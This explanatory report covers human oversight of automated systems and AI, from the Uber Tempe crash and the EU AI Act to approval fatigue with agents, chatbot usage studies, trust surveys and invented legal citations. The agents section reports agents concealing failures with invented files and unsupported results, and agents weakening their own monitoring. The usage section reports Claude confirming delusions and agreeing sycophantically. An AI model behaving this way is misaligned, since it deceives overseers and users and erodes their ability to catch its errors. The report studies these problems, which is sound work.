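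The NTSB called this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine less carefully once they expect it to work. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make the person monitoring it less useful. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. One crash isn't enough to tell how many operators would have behaved this way, and streaming a video is a more deliberate lapse than letting one's mind wander. But Uber could have used recordings from the cameras facing its operators to find out how common such lapses were, and supervisors rarely looked at them.

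Uber had removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and kept Volvo's braking system on. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber thus no longer relied on one person staying alert unaided for a whole shift. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems, but it had no data on how much they improved operators' attention.

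### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

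These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in eight high-risk categories (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duty. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave people more time and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

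The Tempe operator had much of the control that Article 14 calls for. She could see the road, take the wheel and brake at any moment. But her job did not keep her attention on the road, and it is harder to write a law that requires such a job than one that requires a stop button. Article 14 mentions over-reliance, but awareness of the problem may not be enough, since Uber's training had prepared operators for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block.

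### Can a human overseer make a bad system look safe?

Raposo thinks the Act requires too much, but rules about human oversight may also require too little of the organisations that use these systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

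An agency can satisfy a rule that only requires human involvement by having an official sign off on every output. Letting officials override the system gives them more power, but they may use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overruled a tool's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people than it advised. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When rules call for meaningful oversight, policymakers usually want overseers to understand the system, but explanations often fail to help people spot its mistakes.

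In Green's view, the greater danger is that these rules give the public a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate and objective than its staff, then answer criticism by saying the staff make the final decision. A hospital could have defended the first Epic sepsis model in the same way. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on an official who did not choose the system and cannot change it. The Tempe investigation partly fits this pattern, because the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash but also listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

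Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court that let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge has already decided, and if the score can change the sentence, the court's concerns about its errors still apply.

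The main argument against full automation is that removing people would also remove what they know about each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny results to argue against it, since technical faults are always possible and someone needs to be free to contradict the machine. Green also opposes full automation, but cites Allegheny as evidence on the other side. Green thinks public officials need some discretion because fixed rules can't anticipate every family's or defendant's circumstances.

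Both sides can therefore accept human judgement but disagree about how much protection to expect from it. Judges know things about a case that a risk score leaves out, but this extra information doesn't guarantee that they override the score well. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify it in writing, include evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification for public approval. Allegheny could offer such evidence now, but only because a fault had already affected real families. Another agency could gather it beforehand by testing its staff on past cases with deliberately altered scores.

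### Approving the work of AI agents

AI agents make supervision harder because they act as well as advise. An agent is usually a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. The user then has to judge whether each such step is safe while trying to get their own work done.

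Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this arrangement makes people worse at supervising ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool requests faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are harmless, so users learn to approve them without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that used to keep users' skills in practice.

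Experience only partly protects users from trusting AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also rely too much on AI for work just outside their speciality, such as programming in an unfamiliar language. Beginners may never acquire the skills they would need to judge an agent's work.

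The most worrying part of the argument is that training could make careful review even less likely. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent. Training on ratings can reinforce flattery in chatbots in a similar way.

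An agent's own reports may not help supervisors, because agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing files or presenting unsupported results. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. An alert person would still have to read the better explanations and logs that others hope will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the claim that well-aligned agents will need little supervision. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences can't be relied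 on to produce them if users prefer outputs that make them less careful.

The evidence that supervisors' attention fades is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. Research on complacency covers industrial control, air traffic and driving, and the Tempe crash shows what can happen when attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lost skill partly on users' own accounts and on early research into brain activity during essay writing. The conflicting colonoscopy results are a reason to expect some loss of skill in some settings, but not to assume that every user of agents will lose the ability to supervise them.

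Many proposed remedies make sense even if the loss of skill turns out to be small. An agent could work freely within set limits and ask for permission only before consequential actions, or group related changes so that the user can review them together. Software could check whatever doesn't require human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

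Employers can measure oversight by planting known errors in an agent's output. Suppose a reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 requests. The employer can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the agent is right 99% of the time or the reviewer has stopped reading. But if the employer has planted 20 errors and the reviewer catches only eight, the reviewer is probably missing many real errors too, provided the planted ones are about as hard to spot. The employer would need to intercept the other 12 before they did harm.

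This kind of testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish people for being tired. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risks of surveillance and of people working to score well on the measure, and say more research is needed on how best to use such monitoring.

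## What usage records, surveys and court cases show about trust in chatbots

Researchers study everyday trust in chatbots, such as when people ask about their marriage or a contract, through conversation records, surveys and court cases. They rely on these sources because nobody plants errors in the chatbot's answers to see whether people catch them, as an employer can do with an agent's work. Records and surveys seldom show both whether the chatbot was wrong and whether the person acted on its answer. Court cases often show both, but only for mistakes that somebody caught.

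### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

To find out how often a chatbot undermines its users' judgement, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause one of three problems:

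- Distorted beliefs: the user could come to believe something false. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Distorted value judgements: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user does so systematically.
- Distorted actions: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, this covers many areas of life.

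A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these.

The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one problem, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in conversations about relationships.

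Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In some severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In others, Claude wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people would never return to the chat to say what happened.

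The severe rates could be too high or too low. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure.

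### Why users rated these conversations highly

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This may be because people enjoy agreement, which would fit the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may want to defer to the chatbot.

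The data aren't enough to establish the reason. Only some users left ratings, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have acted against their values gave lower ratings than average and often expressed regret, but those who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average. People can mark a chatbot down for misleading them only if they notice, so ratings are least useful for detecting the most successful deceptions.

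This could be a problem because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. It chose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Its choices made little difference to the share of harmful replies. Training with this model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

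### Consequential tasks in 250,000 conversations

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, the Stanford group reported that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations.

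In the Stanford paper *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations from April and May 2026 by what could go wrong, who would be affected and whether a mistake could be undone. They report that 56% of the conversations they could assess were consequential or high-stakes. Because 34% of all conversations contained no task to assess, these made up about 37% of all conversations (0.66 × 56%).

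| Stakes | Typical meaning | Share of assessable conversations | Users mainly reworked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and easy to undo | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Moderate effects, partly reversible | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Affects others or is hard to undo | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | Irreversible, or major legal, financial or public effects | 12% | 52% |

Users seemed to stay in charge. In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. The share of users who used an answer without visible changes was 21% for the least important tasks and 13% for the most important. High-stakes conversations were almost twice as long as ephemeral ones.

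In the last row of the table, people reworked answers less often than in the row above, and Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But each conversation received only one label, and the share in which people mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may have nothing to rework, and asking more questions can be a sensible way to check the answer.

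People can also bring an important task to a chatbot without trusting it with the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" only for adopting an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, a person who asks Claude to draft a contract and then takes the draft to a lawyer has not delegated the decision. The Stanford data can't show whether someone did this or signed the draft immediately.

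Evidence from other chatbots suggests that people keep some decisions for themselves. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions with ChatGPT and Gemini by 6,304 people in the United States and India. On financial matters, people mostly wanted information or help forming a judgement and rarely asked the chatbot to act for them. This may partly reflect what the products could do at the time. A person who makes the payment can also still be relying entirely on the chatbot's advice.

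### People use AI that they say they distrust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, used online panels to survey people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of the more than 48,000 respondents used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

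Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 58% of respondents considered AI untrustworthy, a larger share than in a study done before ChatGPT's release. Still, 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits. In Australia, half of respondents used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it, according to HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*.

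These answers can be consistent. A person can distrust AI in general and still use a chatbot to plan a meal, because a mistake would do little harm. Someone else may use one for important work but check everything, or use one only because an employer expects it. Online panels miss people who are offline, so the survey may overstate use. Its answers are also almost two years old.

A distrustful user could still rely on a chatbot too much. The experiment comparing self-rated reliance with behaviour showed that people's ratings only loosely predict what they do. However, in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

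In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about particular tasks instead of AI in general. The workers gave 936 examples of work with AI. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

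Workers may have trusted the AI most on simple tasks, where thinking less would be reasonable, so the findings don't establish that trust made them think less. The workers also judged their own thinking, and nobody checked whether they missed errors. To show that misplaced trust was responsible, researchers would have to change workers' trust, hold the task constant and count the mistakes the workers missed.

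In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often wanted AI to do much of a task but leave important decisions or final approval to them. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". They were more willing to give up control of routine work. In 76.8% of responses about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of those about translation, they wanted the AI to do the job on its own. Final approval protects people only if they review the work properly, and the research on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that they do.

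### Young people, companions and loneliness

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In a separate survey in 11 countries by the organisation Young Life, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those who had one found it easier to open up to than certain friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

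Confiding in a chatbot involves trust, but someone who asks it for advice may not follow that advice. Many people with an AI companion also don't rate the relationship highly. In Gallup's survey, almost half of the Australians with a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI companionship affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. For example, moving to a new town could make a young person lonely and also leave them more time for a chatbot.

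A made-up example shows how the link could arise even if companions had no effect on anyone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely people and 26% of the others try a companion, which makes 150 lonely users and 182 who are not lonely. About 45% of users are then lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

Companions could even be reducing loneliness. If 30 of the 150 lonely users stopped being lonely because of them, 36% of users would still be lonely, against 22% of non-users. A single survey can't distinguish this from harm. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, randomly choose who gets a companion. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. Those results are evidence against large benefits, but they don't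 show that companions cause the loneliness in Gallup's survey.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court records can show both a chatbot's mistake and its consequences. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that never existed. The mistake is easy to catch because anyone can look up the case.

In August 2025 Judge Alison Bachus of the federal court in Arizona ruled on a brief of this kind, in an appeal over a denied Social Security claim. Cronkite News (2025) reports that the brief cited *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*. Each citation had a case number and the initials of a real judge in the same court, but none of the cases existed.

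The names were plausible too, because people who appeal these decisions sue the head of the Social Security Administration, and Carolyn Colvin and Nancy Berryhill had both led it. A reader who knew this area of law would have seen nothing wrong in the citations themselves. Bachus found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" and sanctioned the lawyer. Bachus described some of the faults as consistent with AI hallucinations, an inference from the text of the brief.

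The lawyer in another case, *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), clearly relied too much on AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records that the lawyer admitted using AI to draft a motion without independently verifying its citations. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 1,545 cases worldwide on 4 June 2026. By October it listed 1,492 from the United States alone, and 587 American cases involved a lawyer, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. Other cases came from people representing themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

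The cases show that trained professionals, with their reputations at risk, can submit a chatbot's inventions to a court, but not how often this happens. Charlotin generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the database misses any that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, either. If American lawyers had produced 100,000 such filings in 2026, the 361 decisions would represent about 0.4% of them, compared with about 0.004% if they had produced 10 million.

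The increase is just as hard to interpret, because lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may have started using AI, or judges and opponents may have begun checking citations more closely. Pfefferkorn, of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. But there might have been even more cases without those measures.

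UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Such tests can't supply the missing rate, because the number of errors that reach a court depends on how often lawyers check the answers, which neither the tests nor the database measures.

### Why active users can still miss mistakes

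The conversation records seem more reassuring than the laboratory results. In experiments, people adopted most of the wrong answers an AI gave them, while Claude's users usually led the conversation and reworked its answers. The experimenters had planted errors or chosen questions the AI would get wrong, so Claude's users may have seen fewer mistakes, which could explain part of the difference.

Another reason is that users can rework an answer without checking it. A lawyer can rewrite every paragraph of a chatbot's draft but leave an invented case in place. Shao and colleagues would count this as active use of the answer, though it would be scored as a failure in an experiment on over-reliance.

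Their figures on "friction", meaning anything that slows a user's progress, have a similar gap. About half of the conversations contained some, and hallucination was the source in 8.3% of those, or about 4% of all conversations. An invented fact that the user believes may cause no friction, so this figure measures neither Claude's error rate nor the rate at which users catch its errors.

Many of the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, longer than most laboratory chats. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design did not raise trust, but they tested only short chats. In the records, users who were more attached to Claude, or treated it more as an authority, showed more signs of actual harm. This correlation doesn't show that human-like design caused the attachment, but it is a reason to run longer experiments.

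### What outside researchers can't check

Both Claude studies used the same Anthropic tool, in which a Claude model reads the conversations and answers the researchers' questions about them, so any errors in the tool could affect both. The Stanford group wrote its own questions and reached its own conclusions, but it saw only totals and summaries, not the conversations themselves.

To test their questions, Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations for each question. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so they revised the wording of the questions until all the answers matched. But wording tuned to ten conversations may fail on others. Even without tuning, a model that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about once in nine tries.

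Anthropic acknowledges that some questions that worked well on the public conversations gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. It also says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's written summaries tend to exaggerate problems and shouldn't be used to measure how common harms are. That warning applies more to the descriptions of severe cases than to the 0.076% figure, which comes from ratings on a fixed scale with an option for "none".

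Anthropic chose the three groups, paid to run the analyses and reviewed the results before sharing them. It redacted or removed summaries covering 4.28% of the Stanford conversations because they described how users got around its safeguards. The agreements let the groups publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic released the data the groups had received. An outside team at Imperial College London audited the data for privacy but did not check its accuracy.

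The samples also left out business customers, and the Stanford sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, to which users can hand over the most work. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently and attract different people. Even full access to every conversation would not show what people did after closing the chat.

Researchers could count how many wrong answers people act on by asking volunteers to share their conversations, checking the chatbot's answers, and asking the volunteers a few weeks later what they had done. Such a study would cover far fewer than 250,000 conversations, and people may behave more carefully when they know that someone will read their chats.
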